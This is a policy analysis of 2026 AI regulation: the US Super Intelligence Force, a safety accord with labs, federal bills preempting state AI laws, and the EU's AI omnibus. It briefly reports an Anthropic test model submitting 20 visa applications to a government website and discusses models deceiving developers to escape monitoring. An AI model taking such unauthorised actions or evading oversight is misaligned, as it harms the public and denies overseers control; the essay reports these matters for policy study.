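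Five days later, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Its vice chairs are Emil Michael from the Pentagon, Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office, and Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

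The Force's first test came within days, when Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's public website. The department processed none of them. In a statement on 9 October, the Force's leaders told all AI companies to report such incidents immediately and repair the harm, and called this "not optional". But *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) notes that the statement gave no penalty or means of enforcement.

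The Force adopted its charter at a meeting on 15 October. The charter gave it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reports that the Force asked the president's science advisers to study three areas of risk: cybersecurity and infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". Members did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Michael took charge of building the system companies will use to report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks.

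The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the White House published deadlines that the six companies had accepted. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), each company must form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, it must have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. A company could meet the first deadline by hiring an auditor on 31 December, because there is no deadline for finishing the audit.

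The audits could also be weak if companies choose and pay their own auditors, because the accord has no regulator that sets minimum requirements and can take away an auditor's licence. Bullock, writing about an Illinois law that requires audits of AI developers, argues that without such a regulator, auditors who depend on developers for business will compete to cause them the least trouble.

### How well selection explains these measures

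The subjects of the 2026 measures fit the view fairly well. All the measures deal with hacking, dangerous weapons or foreign access, and none sets a rule on discrimination. The Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination (Pillsbury, 2026), even as the administration was asking for more safety testing for security risks.

Party politics, rather than the security agenda, could explain much of this. Many Republicans would oppose Colorado's law even if nobody had linked AI safety to security. But a Labour government in Britain also stopped its AI institute working on bias when it shifted the institute's focus to security, so American politics can't be the whole explanation.

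The accord is much harder to reconcile with this view. Monitoring alignment falls outside the four subjects that should survive, and a board committee is an unlikely way to keep out Chinese spies. In its October statement, the Force went further, demanding "immediate and full transparency" towards the public and help for "any harmed Americans". If the view were right, a security agenda would drop rules on disclosure and remedies for ordinary people.

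The accord counts against the view when judged by the original four subjects. Someone who holds the view could answer that a model that hacks into a government website is a security threat, so any rule that helps prevent this is a security rule. This reasonably describes how officials now think, but it fails as a defence of the view, because if every surviving rule is relabelled a security rule, nothing could show the view to be wrong.

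Of the five measures, only the ban on foreign access to Fable 5 had clear legal power over a developer, and it was also the most purely security-focused. The June order is voluntary, so a security purpose doesn't guarantee legal force. But the wider promises about alignment, audits, boards and public disclosure have no identified legal power behind them. Linking safety to security seems to have let broader safety rules onto the agenda in 2026 while reserving legal compulsion for narrow ones.

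### Whether the measures will last

The 2026 measures are easier to undo than Biden's reporting duty, which ended in a day even though it had a statute behind it. A company that leaves the accord breaks no law, and the June order states that it creates no right enforceable in court. A later president could drop both, or the current one could lose interest. The accord says it may eventually make sense to turn its terms into law, but the companies committed to them without waiting for legislation.

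The administration is also divided. Curi reports that Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, have encouraged some oversight, while Michael is wary of rules that might slow developers down. So Michael, who is building the incident reporting system, is one of the people most sceptical of regulation. If he builds a weak system, the demand for reports could survive on paper but not be enforced.

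Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to notice such failures. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 27 other groups, ranging from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen, asked Trump to publish the review framework. They accepted that some parts might have to stay confidential, but argued that a framework known only to the largest companies could entrench those companies' models and help them capture their regulator. Representative Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wants AI overseen by a civilian agency that people can see and question. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime", so the secrecy troubles opponents of regulation as well as supporters.

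### The case for speed and secrecy

Officials who defend this route argue first that Congress is too slow. Kupor told Curi that the worst mistake would be to assume "a static set of knowledge" and base rules on it that have unintended effects. There is some evidence for his view, since the administration set up a review in two months and used it on models from three leading developers within two more, while bipartisan Senate talks on a safety bill were still stuck.

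Kupor and other officials also believe that external audits and reports to boards carry serious consequences under securities law. Once an auditor has warned a board in writing about a dangerous model, a company that tells investors everything is fine may face lawsuits. This gives the accord more force than its voluntary wording suggests. But securities law protects people who buy shares. If an AI model damaged a hospital's computers, the hospital would get nothing from a shareholders' lawsuit, and neither would the rejected job applicant.

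The case for classifying the tests themselves is strong. The NSA knows methods of attack that it can't reveal without helping attackers, and a developer that knew the exact benchmark could train a model to look harmless on it. Neither reason applies to the definition of a covered model, the steps of the review or the way officials choose trusted partners, all of which officials could publish without revealing the tests.

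The need for speed likewise justifies postponing a hearing until after the government acts, but not skipping it. When the US aviation regulator suspends an airline's certificate in an emergency, its order takes effect at once. The airline has two days to ask a separate safety board to review whether there was an emergency, and the board has five days to decide. A similar procedure would have let the Commerce Department block access to Fable 5 on 12 June and given Anthropic an answer before the end of the month.

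## Do federal packages that displace state AI laws strengthen safety rules?

The White House could act alone on frontier models in 2026 partly because Congress had passed no general law on them. Members of Congress had tried, and most of their packages since 2025 included a preemption clause, which would displace state laws on AI. Supporters of preemption offered something different in return each time, so the packages show roughly what they would have to concede to get it passed.

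The three views of bundling disagree more about preemption than about any issue discussed so far. If bundling helps safety rules become law, preemption may be the concession that finally gets Congress to require audits and incident reports nationwide. If industrial goals crowd out safety rules, preemption is a way to remove state laws and put little in their place. If security priorities determine which rules survive, a federal package is likely to keep duties related to cyberattacks and weapons but displace state laws on discrimination and children's chatbots.

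The answer matters because states have written most of the binding safety rules for American AI developers. California, New York and Illinois have laws on frontier models, and states such as Texas and Colorado have laws on particular harms.

### A ten-year ban in a budget bill

In May 2025 the House voted 215 to 214 to pass Donald Trump's budget bill, which included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, states could not have enforced laws that "limit," "restrict," or "regulate" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, but could have kept laws that make AI easier to use. The bill offered no federal safety rules in exchange. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, who had voted for the bill, said afterwards that she hadn't known about the moratorium and would have voted no if she had. Busy legislators can evidently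 pass a clause against regulation without noticing it in a very long bill, just as they can pass a safety rule that way.

In the Senate, the moratorium conflicted with the Byrd rule because a plain ban on state AI laws changes neither spending nor revenue. In June, the Senate Commerce Committee, led by Ted Cruz, therefore tied the ban to federal funding. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reported that under the new text, states had to comply with the moratorium to receive money from a federal broadband programme. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the rule, accepted this condition after Cruz limited it to $500 million of new money.

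This got the clause past the Byrd rule but weakened it from a ban to a condition on a grant. A state could now keep its AI laws by turning down its share of the new money, which California could easily have afforded to do. Opponents feared that the wording still put older broadband grants at risk, which would have made refusing much more expensive.

Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, objected to the moratorium because her state protects musicians from AI imitations of their voices. At the end of June she and Cruz agreed on a five-year version. It exempted laws on child safety and on people's voices and likenesses, but only if they didn't place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Companies could have used that condition to challenge nearly any of the exempted laws, and Blackburn abandoned the deal a day later. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

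The margin overstates the opposition, because Cruz himself voted for removal once he was clearly going to lose. Senators could remove the moratorium and still pass the rest of the bill, which Trump signed three days later, so nobody who wanted the bill's tax cuts had to fight for the moratorium. Bargaining theory predicts this for riders that legislators can strike separately, and in this case the rider was one that the AI industry wanted.

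### The defence bill and the executive order

Supporters tried again that autumn with the defence bill for fiscal 2026, this time with Trump's public backing, but negotiators left the clause out in December. According to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*, John Thune, the Senate Republican leader, called the measure "controversial" and said both sides were "kind of dug in". He described a possible White House compromise that might let states keep some of their powers, but he mentioned no federal safety rule to make up for the powers they would lose.

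The same article mentions a $150 million lobbying fight over state AI laws. Americans for Responsible Innovation, one of the leading groups in that fight, supported state laws partly because it expected them to pass much faster than federal ones. That expectation made preemption harder to accept, because the group would lose the state laws it hoped to win in the next year as well as existing ones.

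Opponents in both parties could keep preemption out of the must-pass bill before the final vote, just as opponents had kept out chip controls that year. Its failure suggests that there are real limits on what a must-pass bill can carry, even with the president's support.

On 11 December 2025 Trump issued an executive order aimed at state AI laws. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge those laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones. It also threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with laws on the list, much as Cruz's clause had done. A president can't repeal a state law, so the order's effect depended on how judges ruled and how badly states needed the money. The order also called for officials to write a preemption proposal for Congress.

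The order should have made preemption's supporters a little less willing to make concessions for a federal law, because they could now get some of what they wanted without one. But lawsuits are slow and may fail, and states kept legislating. Illinois passed its frontier law in 2026, with audits that neither California nor New York requires. Each new state law gave developers more to gain from preemption, and so a reason to concede more to get it.

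### Protection for children and performers

By June 2026, supporters of preempting state AI laws were offering new federal protections in return. One proposal offered age verification and two bills, the Kids Online Safety Act and the NO FAKES Act, in exchange for three years of preemption. The Kids Online Safety Act would require online platforms to take reasonable care to prevent certain harms to minors. The NO FAKES Act would give people rights over AI copies of their voices and likenesses.

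The offer suited Blackburn, who had helped write both acts and whose deal with Cruz had collapsed over protections for children and performers. But it had little for people worried about AI-assisted weapons or models escaping human control, and a general preemption clause would have displaced the state laws they had won. The trade, which did not become law, would have helped one group of advocates and hurt another, as vote trading can.

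This offer is also rather weak evidence about AI safety rules, because neither act is mainly about how companies build AI models. It mainly shows that by mid-2026 supporters of preemption had to offer more than a few exemptions to get it, and that they were looking for several different groups that might accept concessions in return for their support.

### The Great American AI Act

AI safety advocates received a much larger offer on 4 June 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Obernolte, a California Republican, had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption. Bullock writes that Anthropic's announcement about Mythos's hacking abilities motivated Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, to support the bill. Trahan, who had wanted more oversight of AI, accepted broad preemption, while Obernolte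 accepted binding duties on developers despite having backed the 2025 moratorium.

Many of the draft's 45 sections have little to do with frontier safety, such as those on AI education in schools and a study of whether officials press AI companies to censor their products. The draft would also require employers to give 60 days' notice of mass layoffs in which AI was a "substantial factor". It includes text from several existing bipartisan bills, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). One of those bills would establish CAISI, the federal testing centre, in law, which Congress failed to do for the centre's predecessor at the end of 2024.

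Safety advocates stood to gain four main things:

- CAISI would get $100 million a year and become a regulator, separate from the standards agency that houses it.
- Large frontier developers would publish safety frameworks, which explain how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Frontier developers would also report on new models and serious incidents.
- Auditors licensed by CAISI would check large developers' risk controls twice a year.
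- Developers that broke the rules could face fines of up to $1 million a day.

In exchange, no state could have a law "specifically regulating" the development of AI models for three years.

Bullock argues that advocates would have gained something from the federal duties even though similar ones already exist in state law, mainly because the federal government can write detailed regulations and enforce them. California's law requires a published framework but gives the state no realistic way to demand a good one. xAI complies with a brief, general description of its practices. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could have set a minimum quality for these documents. It could also have set rules on auditors' conflicts of interest and taken away the licences of bad auditors, which Illinois can't do under its law.

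The draft was weaker than state law in other ways. It allowed 15 days to report most critical incidents, as California does, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that the draft's definition of a critical incident left out cases where a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring. The whistleblower section protected employees who reported violations of federal law, but not those who reported a serious danger that broke no law. Bullock could not find a clear penalty for a developer that hired an auditor, handed over its records and then ignored the auditor's advice.

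Even a well-written audit rule would depend on the people in charge. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has generally been sceptical about AI safety, so the early audits might have been weak. Bullock still sees value in creating the legal powers before an emergency, because building a competent regulator takes years. This is a good argument for passing the federal duties, but not for giving up state laws to get them.

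House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports that labour groups, civil society and AI safety advocates also criticised the preemption clause. The layoff notices evidently did not win over the unions. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's focus on catastrophic risk, but told reporters that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts", according to ArcaMax.

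### One-to-one preemption

Bullock would accept "one-to-one" preemption, in which federal law displaces a state rule only if it puts a comparable rule in its place. For example, a national audit rule would replace a state's audit rule, but the state's laws on chatbots for children would stay as they were. Bullock calls this a very reasonable compromise and expects most AI safety groups that opposed the draft to support it on those terms, or at least stop fighting it.

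Some commentators thought the June draft already worked this way and would displace only the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws. Whether they were right depends on how courts would read "specifically regulating", a phrase that no existing preemption law uses. Bullock compares it with two more familiar phrases. A law that preempts anything "relating to" a subject is very broad, because it can preempt a state law that merely refers to the subject. The federal law on spam email preempts state laws that "expressly" regulate commercial email, so courts mostly look at what a state law openly regulates. "Specifically regulating" falls between the two, and courts would probably consider what a state law does in practice.

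Federal law stops states from regulating how slaughterhouses operate. California banned the sale of meat from pigs that had been treated inhumanely, and argued that it was regulating sales. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court ruled that federal law preempted the ban because it worked as an order to slaughterhouses. Otherwise, any state could regulate slaughterhouses by banning the sale of their meat.

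The June draft exempted state laws on "post-deployment activities", which would seem to cover a ban on offering chatbots that encourage children to harm themselves. But if a company could comply only by retraining its model, a judge might decide that the ban regulates development. Many laws could be read this way, because the draft's definition of development included fine-tuning a model and deciding whether it is safe enough to release.

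Bullock thinks the draft would almost certainly have displaced parts of Texas's AI law, which forbids developing AI systems with the intention of producing child sexual abuse material, as well as Colorado's SB 189, which replaced the state's earlier law on algorithmic bias with lighter duties. Laws like Idaho's on conversational AI might or might not have survived. The Future of Privacy Forum is more cautious. It expects the clause to affect the three frontier laws most and is uncertain about the rest. Even on this reading, companies would have had a new argument against state laws that the draft did not replace.

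This part of the draft fits the view that safety rules survive in a security agenda only if they serve security. The strongest new federal duties concerned catastrophic risk, while the state laws the draft could displace included rules on children and discrimination. Bullock also thought it politically senseless to displace popular child safety laws in a bill with no child safety rules. The proposed trade for the Kids Online Safety Act had the opposite problem, since it offered protections for children but no audits of frontier models.

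Bullock worried even more about losing future state laws. States had been passing AI laws much faster than Congress, and a ban from 2027 through 2029 would have blocked new state rules on AI development. If AI becomes much more dangerous in that time, voters may demand laws that legislators would not consider today. Congress could still act, but if it didn't, the 2026 rules might stay in place long after they became inadequate. Bullock therefore judged the June draft harmful overall, despite calling its federal framework the best anyone had proposed.

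The argument is strongest for people who expect fast progress in AI and a slow Congress. Someone who thinks the federal government will need expert regulators within two years might accept a three-year ban on state AI laws in order to start building that expertise now. But fast progress would also make those three years an especially bad time to stop states from acting. A narrower preemption clause avoids most of this dilemma, since states could keep legislating on whatever the federal rules leave out.

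### The case for a single national rule

Supporters of preemption have a stronger case than the 2025 moratorium suggested. AI companies usually offer the same model across the country and can't easily train one version for Illinois and another for Texas. If state rules conflict, a company may have to follow the strictest one everywhere. California's legislators would then in effect be regulating companies and users in states whose voters never elected them.

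According to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*, the White House's framework for Congress describes AI development as "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security. The White House therefore asks Congress to replace state laws that impose "undue burdens" with a minimally burdensome national standard. States would keep general laws that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud, as well as control over where companies build data centres and how state agencies use AI.

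Obernolte makes a similar argument in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), where he promises to protect Americans from catastrophic risk while giving developers "clear rules of the road". National rules would also help start-ups, since a company with ten employees can't keep up with new bills in 50 states. The case goes beyond industry's convenience, because one well-funded national regulator could hire experts many states could never afford.

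The patchwork of state laws on frontier safety is still quite small, though. California, New York and Illinois have nearly the same transparency rules, and most of the duties apply only to the largest developers. Differing state rules on hiring software, chatbots and deepfakes cause a bigger compliance problem, but replacing them would require federal rules on each subject. The White House framework proposes a light national standard but does not show that this standard would protect people as well as the state laws it would replace.

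Congress could also set a federal minimum and let states go further. Companies would get a common starting point, and citizens of stricter states would keep their protection. But because states could still pass new laws, a company that mainly wants an end to unpredictable state rules would gain little, and may oppose the minimum as one more layer of regulation. Most of the bargaining after June was about how much certainty developers would get in return for stronger federal duties.

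### The frontier core becomes a bill

Seven weeks after publishing the draft, Obernolte and Trahan introduced its frontier safety rules as a separate bill with two Republican and two Democratic co-sponsors (Jay Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). They left out most of the draft's other material, including the parts on schools and layoffs, and replaced its broad preemption clause.

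The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would preempt new state obligations on developers related to catastrophic risk in three areas: transparency, outside audits and incident reports. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. States would keep their general laws and could still regulate how people use AI, as long as they didn't place duties on developers' training or release of models. They could also pass laws to protect minors from AI. The preemption clause comes close to Bullock's one-to-one exchange.

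| Matter | State frontier laws | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks | Large developers publish them | The same, with federal minimum standards | The same, with federal minimum standards |
| Outside audits | Illinois only, without licensed auditors | Every six months, by licensed auditors | Yearly for large developers; licensed assessors as well for the very largest |
| Deadline for most incident reports | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York and Illinois | 15 days | 72 hours |
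| Whistleblowers | Protection in California and Illinois | Protection for reporting violations of federal law | No new protection |
| Emergency power to stop a model | None | None | Commerce secretary can suspend or restrict it |

The July bill would give the commerce secretary emergency power to suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A first order could last up to 45 days, and the developer could ask for a hearing within ten days of receiving it. A later order could last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only with new evidence that the danger remained. Breaking an order could cost a company $10 million a day, and people who wilfully broke one could go to prison.

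This power would also protect developers, because no federal official, including the president, could use any other law to restrict a model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. After the sudden ban on foreign access to Fable 5 in June, a fixed procedure with a hearing mattered a lot to AI companies. The government could still restrict a model on other grounds, such as ordinary export control, but the protection gave developers a reason to support the bill that didn't depend on weakening state laws.

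Reducing the size of the package had drawbacks for safety advocates. The smaller version dropped the whistleblower section and the $100 million a year for CAISI. A new under secretary of commerce would run the system, but the bill set aside no money for the office. The under secretary could also raise the computing and spending thresholds for coverage but not lower them. If developers learn to train dangerous models with less computing power, some of those models could fall outside the law.

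The preemption clause was narrower than before but had no end date. Its limits on states would have applied without delay, while companies would not have had to publish frameworks or undergo their first yearly audits until at least a year after the bill became law. According to the sponsors' summary, the bill would have displaced the three state frontier laws, so people in those states could have lost protection for a time. The clause itself was less clear about existing laws, since it barred only "new substantive obligations", and Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* describes it as covering "new state laws".

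The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which works on independent audits, asked for state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready. That would fix the timing problem but not the lack of an end date. It also would not help if a court struck down the federal duty to publish safety information, perhaps as a violation of free speech, because the preemption section would not automatically give states their powers back.

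Despite these problems, the smaller bill won much more support. *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act "the best proposal (so far)"*, from Lori Trahan's office, reports that Public Knowledge, a consumer group, opposed the June draft over preemption but backed the July bill after the sponsors narrowed the preemption clause. Bullock called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction" in the office's collection of reactions, *Broad Coalition Lauds Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*. A sponsor's press office chooses favourable quotes, but Public Knowledge's change of position within two months is good evidence that the clause's breadth had been a real obstacle and not an excuse.

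The change also weakens the idea that safety rules need a large package. Provisions on schools, layoffs and cyberthreat sharing had won little support for the frontier rules in June, and the rules gained support after the sponsors removed those provisions. The July bill still packaged audits with preemption, but nearly everything in it concerned the same subject, which made the link more substantive and less tactical in Ernst Haas's terms.

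Despite support from advocates, a law was still a long way off. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). In November Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act that would leave stronger state laws in place. Obernolte, who had led the July bill with her, is not a formal sponsor of the new version, though Trahan says they are still talking.

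### Three bills without broad preemption

On 4 December 2026, Congress had three serious frontier AI bills pending. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) points out that none would preempt stronger state laws, and calls this a "remarkable shift" in what is politically acceptable.

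The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Both would rely on independent organisations to test or assess models.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, is the strongest bill on paper. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against other people. CAISI could also require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep humans involved in AI research. However, most of these measures would not start for 18 months, so the bill might do little in its first year.

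The table includes only what each package offered on safety, and leaves out benefits such as tax cuts and military pay.

| Package | What safety advocates would gain | What they would lose | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget bill, 2025 | Nothing | Most state AI laws for ten years, or for states that took the new broadband money | Senate removed the clause, 99 to 1 |
| Cruz–Blackburn compromise, June 2025 | Conditional exemptions for child safety and likeness laws | Other state AI laws for five years, if states took the money | Blackburn withdrew within a day |
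| Defence bill, December 2025 | No federal safety rule in return | State AI laws, with some powers possibly left to states | Negotiators left it out; executive order followed |
| Child safety and likeness trade, June 2026 | Federal protections for children and performers | State AI laws for three years | Not enacted |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Audits, safety frameworks, incident reports, money for CAISI | State laws on AI development for three years | Replaced by a narrower bill |
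| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Similar duties, faster incident reports, power to stop a model | State rules in three areas of catastrophic risk, with no end date | Replaced by a revised version |
| FRONTIER Act, revised, November 2026 | Federal oversight of frontier models | No stronger state laws | Pending |
| MONITOR and SAFE AI, December 2026 | Approval before release in the first; government evaluators and liability in the second | No stronger state laws | Pending |

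Supporters of preemption are clearly offering more on safety than they did in 2025, when they wanted to suspend nearly all state AI regulation and offered nothing on safety in return. A year later, Obernolte was offering audits, fines and an emergency power to stop a model, and asking to preempt state law in three narrow areas. Unlike the safety bloc in the payoff example, real advocates had state laws to fall back on, so they could hold out for more.

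None of these offers has secured preemption, so exactly what concessions it would require is still unknown. Safety advocates refused several offers, but many of them liked the July terms, which suggests that they will give up a state rule in exchange for a federal rule on the same subject. They are much less willing to give up child safety or discrimination laws in exchange for frontier audits. AI incidents and the November elections have probably increased the concessions required. Democrats will control Congress from January, so they now have less reason to accept a deal they dislike.

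A law without preemption may still be hard to pass. Trahan lost Obernolte's formal support when she stopped offering preemption, and a Republican president can veto any bill. Maloy, a Republican, supports the SAFE AI draft, which has no broad preemption, so a bill can win a Republican sponsor without it, though one sponsor is far from a majority. If Congress returns to preemption in 2027, the July version is a more realistic starting point than the moratorium, ideally with an end date and a rule that keeps state laws in force until federal regulators are ready to enforce the replacements.

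## Did the EU's competitiveness package cut paperwork or protection?

When US talks on preemption failed, state AI laws stayed in force and nobody had to do anything new. But if the Brussels negotiations had failed in spring 2026, new duties would have applied within months, because the AI Act's high-risk requirements for areas such as hiring and credit were due to start on 2 August. Only an amendment passed before then could stop them. That amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July.

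The European Commission proposed the package on 19 November 2025, as part of the drive that produced the Competitiveness Compass, and promised to reduce burdens "without lowering the protection of health, safety and fundamental rights". Stan (2026), in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*, reports that industry finds the drive too slow while digital-rights groups think it goes too far. Safety advocates have little to fear from packages like this one if legislators can reopen a safety law and remove only useless paperwork. But if protection tends to go too, they have a reason to resist any reopening, however sensible its stated purpose.

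### How the deadline changed the bargaining

A company usually shows that its product complies with EU law by following a harmonised standard, a technical document that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Regulators then presume that the product meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The standards for high-risk AI were late, so without the omnibus, a company selling hiring software would have had to guess how much data quality or human oversight was enough, and a regulator might later have disagreed.

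By April 2026 hardly anyone in the negotiations opposed a delay. The legal news site Conventus Law reports that the Council adopted its position on 13 March and Parliament followed on 26 March, by 569 votes to 45. Both accepted the start dates that later became law. They still had to settle the rest of the bill, and IAPP's *Notes from the AI Governance Center* says negotiators had scheduled only two sessions, the second on 28 April.

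They had less time than the August date suggests, because lawyers and translators have to revise a deal before both institutions approve it and the EU publishes it. These steps took 81 days for the omnibus. At the same pace, a deal on 14 May would have come into force on 3 August, a day late.

The companies and governments that most needed a delay for hiring and credit systems were therefore in a weak bargaining position. Makers of regulated products were in a stronger one because their duties weren't due until August 2027. Negotiators who wanted changes for those manufacturers could hold up the whole bill, knowing that if it failed, other industries' duties would take effect first. Separate bills for the two groups would have removed this advantage.

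The deadline might also have helped safety advocates, since the high-risk duties would have applied on the original date if negotiations had failed. But those duties would have been weaker in practice because there were no standards and many countries had been slow to name an enforcement authority. Opponents of the delay had also won only 45 votes in Parliament, far too few to block a deal or win major concessions in exchange for one.

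Another bill from the same simplification package, covering data protection, cookie banners and the use of personal data to train AI, had no comparable deadline. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that member states agreed on their position only on 21 October 2026. The Council needed eleven months for that bill and less than four for the AI omnibus. Some of the difference must come from how controversial changes to data protection law are, but the AI omnibus's deadline probably explains a good part of it.

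### The failed round and the May deal

The session on 28 April lasted 12 hours and ended without a deal. Reuters' *EU countries, lawmakers fail to reach deal on watered-down AI rules* (2026) quotes an official from Cyprus, which was chairing the Council, as saying that an agreement with Parliament "was not possible". Table.Media's *AI omnibus* (2026) names AI in industrial products and the details of a ban on nudification apps as the two sticking points. Parliament blamed the Council for refusing to compromise.

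The dispute about products was over how the AI Act should apply to a product that already has its own safety law. The Act sorts these laws into two lists. For products on the first list, such as medical devices, its high-risk duties apply directly, alongside the product's own law. For those on the second, such as aircraft, the duties apply only once the EU has written them into the product's law. Manufacturers who wanted their products on the second list said two sets of rules meant two sets of checks. Defenders of the first list could reply that ordinary product laws don't deal with problems peculiar to AI, such as bias, unpredictable behaviour and new kinds of cyberattack.

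The Next Web's *EU and Parliament fail to agree on AI Act changes* (2026) describes deep divisions over whether to exempt AI in products from the Act. The Commission hadn't proposed this exemption, and the Council had stayed close to the Commission's text, so the demand probably came from Parliament. If so, Parliament sought both the exemption and the nudification ban, which makes it hard to treat Parliament as the side of safety and the Council as the side of industry.

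Agence Europe's *EU Council and European Parliament reach agreement to simplify AI rules* reports that the negotiators met again on 7 May and reached a deal after nine hours. Nobody has published a record of who gave up what, but the changes to the text show roughly where they compromised. They moved machinery to the second list and left other products on the first. For the products still on the first list, the Commission must decide by August 2027 where a product's own law already protects people at least as well as the AI Act does, and it may then limit the overlapping duties. The negotiators also narrowed the definition of a safety component, the part of a product that can make it high-risk.

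### What happened to each provision

The table compares the 2024 Act with the Commission's proposal and the EU's final regulation. The last column uses the five steps of survival.

| Provision | 2024 Act | Commission's proposal | Final text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk duties in sensitive areas | From 2 August 2026 | Six months after the Commission confirms that standards or other aids are ready; 2 December 2027 at the latest | From 2 December 2027 | Start date: 16 months later |
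| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products | From 2 August 2027 | Twelve months after the same decision; 2 August 2028 at the latest | From 2 August 2028 | Start date: 12 months later |
| AI in machinery | The Act applies directly | No change | Machinery law applies instead, with matching requirements by 2 August 2028 | Scope: unknown until the Commission writes them |
| Product safety components | Parts with a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property | No change | Leaves out AI used only for convenience, performance and the like, unless its failure would endanger health and safety | Scope: slightly narrower |
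| Marking of AI-generated content | From 2 August 2026 | Systems already on sale get until 2 February 2027 | Systems already on sale get until 2 December 2026 | Start date: four months later for older systems |
| Registration of systems that providers consider exempt from high-risk duties | In an EU database | None | In the database, with less information | Text: kept but diluted |
| AI literacy | Companies ensure that staff understand AI well enough | Governments and the Commission encourage companies | Companies take measures to support it, with no guaranteed level | Text: binding but weaker |
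| Sensitive personal data to detect bias | High-risk providers may use it, under strict safeguards | Other providers and all deployers may too, where necessary | The same, but only where strictly necessary | Scope: a wider permission, at some cost to privacy |
| AI Office powers | Supervises AI systems whose provider also made the underlying model | Sole supervisor of these and of AI in very large platforms; details of its powers to follow | Sole supervisor, with exceptions; inspections, fines and daily penalties in the law itself | Enforcement: stronger on paper |
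| Duties on general-purpose models | Documentation and copyright for most; tests and incident reports for the most capable | No change | No change | Survives intact |
| Ban on AI that makes non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | No specific ban | None | From 2 December 2026 | New rule |

Parliament and the Council reversed or softened several of the Commission's cuts. They kept registration, put a literacy duty back on companies, shortened the grace period for content marking and tightened the condition for using sensitive data. They also gave the AI Office more definite powers than the Commission had asked for. The law firm Linklaters, which thought the original simplifications modest, complains that the negotiators weakened them further. These changes count against the idea that industrial goals simply crowded out safety rules, because the cuts should then have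 grown during the negotiations. They did grow for AI in products, the one area where an organised industry still had a clear demand and no deadline of its own.

Some of the omnibus cuts little besides paperwork. Somewhat larger companies may now use the simplified documentation form that the Act originally provided for small ones. A company that has already assessed a system under data protection law can refer to that assessment instead of repeating it, and bodies that certify products under several laws need to submit only one application. These changes are hard to object to. The Commission estimated that its proposal would save between €297 million and €433 million.

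The Commission made no comparable estimate of the harm that delaying the duties might cause. It didn't write an impact assessment, because it considered the changes technical and saw no policy options worth comparing. But delays of six and sixteen months are different options, and the Commission could have estimated how many people would apply for jobs or loans through unchecked systems during each.

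### When a form is also a safeguard

Registration shows how hard it can be to separate paperwork from protection. Suppose a company sells hiring software and decides it isn't high-risk, because it only does a narrow clerical task. The 2024 Act lets the company make that judgment itself but requires it to list the software in an EU database. The Commission proposed dropping the listing requirement. Companies would still have had to write down their reasoning and show it to a regulator on request, but without the listing, the regulator might not know the software existed and so wouldn't know to ask.

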